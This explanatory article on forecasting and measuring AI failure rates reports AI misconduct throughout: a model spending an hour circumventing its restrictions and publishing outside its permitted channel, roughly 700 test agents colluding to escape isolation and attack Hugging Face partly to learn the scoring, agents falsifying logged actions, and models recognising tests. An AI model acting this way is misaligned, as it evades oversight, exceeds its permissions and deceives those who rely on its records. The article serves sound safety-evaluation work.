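The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

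To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own real conversations. This kept the users and tasks the same, so any remaining difference from the real rate came from the test setup. The test setup accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that served real users.

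Tools that change things outside the conversation are harder to test, because an unreleased model acting on live systems can leak private data or delete files. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. Another model had to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked this extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

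This works only for tools that resemble existing ones. A new model may do things with its tools that no earlier model could, and past sessions don't show how the tools would respond. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after such a jump in ability. A developer can give the model few permissions at first and add others one at a time, with a separate test for each.

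### Longer runs and more agents

A longer run gives a model more chances to do something harmful. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation is 0.1% in a run of 10 actions and 39% in a run of 5,000. The chance per action may also rise during a run, as the model forgets instructions or runs out of acceptable ways to finish the task. To check for this, a developer can plot violations per hour against the length of the run. If the line rises, multiplying the rate from short tests by the number of hours will underestimate the number of violations in a long run.

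OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work for very long periods took unwanted actions in limited internal use that the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and then published results outside the channel its users had specified. The restrictions had probably looked stronger than they were because no earlier model had tried for long enough to get around them.

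OpenAI attributes these failures to the model's persistence. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. The post doesn't list the earlier tests or give their results, so outsiders can't calculate how far off any estimate was.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, because a series of actions can lead to an outcome nobody would approve even if each action looks acceptable.

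Agents that communicate can make a rare failure common, as human attackers do when they share a jailbreak. Suppose 1,200 agents work separately and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. On average, 1.2 of them will find one. There is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, and if the agents can share what they find, all 1,200 can then use the same method. Testing one agent at a time would measure the 1 in 1,000 chance correctly but greatly underestimate how many agents could escape.

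### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. First, they asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. Second, they searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, they searched for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how it would be graded or overseen.

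| Source of the conversation | Separate copy called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| New replies to real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

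The second and third columns have very different implications for a failure rate. If the model recognises a share s of the tests, the measured rate is

s × rate when aware + (1 − s) × rate when unaware

Suppose the model fails 10% of the time when it doesn't know it is being tested and never when it does. If it recognises only the 27% of scheming tests in which it says so, the measured failure rate is 7.3%, a modest underestimate. If it recognises 99% of them, usually without saying so, the measured rate is 0.1%, too low by a factor of 100. The separate copy's answers show that the model can recognise nearly all of these tests when asked, but not how often it does so unprompted. Counting only written statements is therefore likely to understate how far the measured rate falls below the true one.

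Building tests from real conversations seems to be the best remedy so far, since all three measures were then close to those for real use. But real conversations contain few of the dangerous situations that alignment tests are meant to cover, so developers still need artificial ones. They can remove obvious clues from these, such as exam-style questions, because the separate copy often relied on the format. They can also run each situation with and without the clues, and treat a low failure rate with caution if it rises when the clues are gone.

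### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an unusual check on earlier estimates because the failure happened in a test that turned out to have a route to real systems. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most its agents could do.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the isolated environment in which the agents worked, but had not found several weaknesses in a software service they could reach. The report gives no estimate from before the incident of how likely an escape was, so the incident can't be compared with a forecast.

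OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. A trial run using only solvable tasks would have missed most of this activity. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join in, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than it allows in its products.

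The third factor was communication between agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined, often after reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Tests of separate agents could not have measured how the agents influenced one another.

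These agents knew they were in a test and attacked Hugging Face anyway. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, and the failure rate measured in testing can be higher or lower than the rate in real use.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise outside systems during such tasks. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. This suggests customers faced a much lower risk, but the figure comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. METR did not assess the safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If 10% of runs had led to an attempt before, one in 1,000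 still would.

A developer needs a separate estimate for each setting where it runs a model. In its July post on long-running models, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its new safeguards in the several weeks since limited use had resumed. The attack on Hugging Face happened during those weeks, in tests that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover.

### A release shelved after tests

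In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This reason identifies a kind of failure, but not its frequency, its severity or the rate OpenAI would have accepted.

The standard probably allowed some failures, since the documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released earlier that month, refers to remaining failures in its alignment tests. The later model may have failed more often or more seriously, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the summer's incidents. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell which, or how large a safety margin OpenAI now requires.

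### Revising the estimate after release

Staged access limits the damage while a developer learns how real use differs from the test. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the model to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. By the rule of three, if a first stage of 10,000 sessions has no serious failures, a second stage of 100,000 could still have up to 30 on average. That bound holds only if the new users resemble the first ones, so a good record with selected businesses is weak evidence of safety with anonymous members of the public.

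Comparing incident counts over time requires a measure of exposure, such as sessions, hours or actions. If incidents fall from 10 a month to 5 while use falls from a million sessions to 100,000, the rate has risen fivefold. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. These incidents establish that the problem is widespread, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs.

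A simple way to combine a forecast with later counts is to treat the forecast as if it came from a failures in b earlier sessions. After k failures in n real sessions, the revised rate is

(a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose the forecast was 2 failures per million sessions and the developer gives it the weight of 500,000 sessions, so a is 1. If 6 failures occur in the first million real sessions, the revised rate is 7 in 1.5 million, or 4.7 per million. With ten times as much weight on the forecast, the revised rate would be 2.7 per million. Since even OpenAI's better forecasts were often wrong by a factor of two or more, a large weight is hard to justify. A serious failure of a kind the tests never covered is a reason to abandon the old forecast for that setting.

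The count also has to allow for failures that the monitoring missed, and the records can be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.

Near misses can reveal a rising risk before anyone is harmed. Suppose a serious incident requires an agent to get past three barriers, and in a million sessions 200 agents pass the first, 10 pass the second and none passes the third. The clean record then depends on the third barrier, which has been tested only ten times and could fail up to 26% of the time. If 100 agents pass the second barrier in the next million sessions, the risk has probably risen about tenfold, even if no serious incident has occurred.

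Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several such warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but they decided the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests two days later, and the main break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

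When a model fails in a new way in use, the developer should rerun the old tests on it. If the model passes, those tests are poor at detecting this failure, and earlier clean results are no evidence that other models are free of it. Counting the kinds of failure found before and after release gives a rough measure of how much the tests miss. If testing found 30 kinds and another 10 appeared in use, the tests caught at most 75%.

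The developer can then turn the failure into a new test and run it on every model still in use. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures with its new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. It published no counts. Each case also needs many replays, because a model won't necessarily repeat the same action. If it misbehaves in 20% of replays, 14 replays give at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

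Training on the new test makes later results harder to interpret, because the model may learn only to avoid that situation. Six days after publishing its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. A developer can keep some versions of the test that use different tools and tasks out of training, and use only those to revise the estimate.
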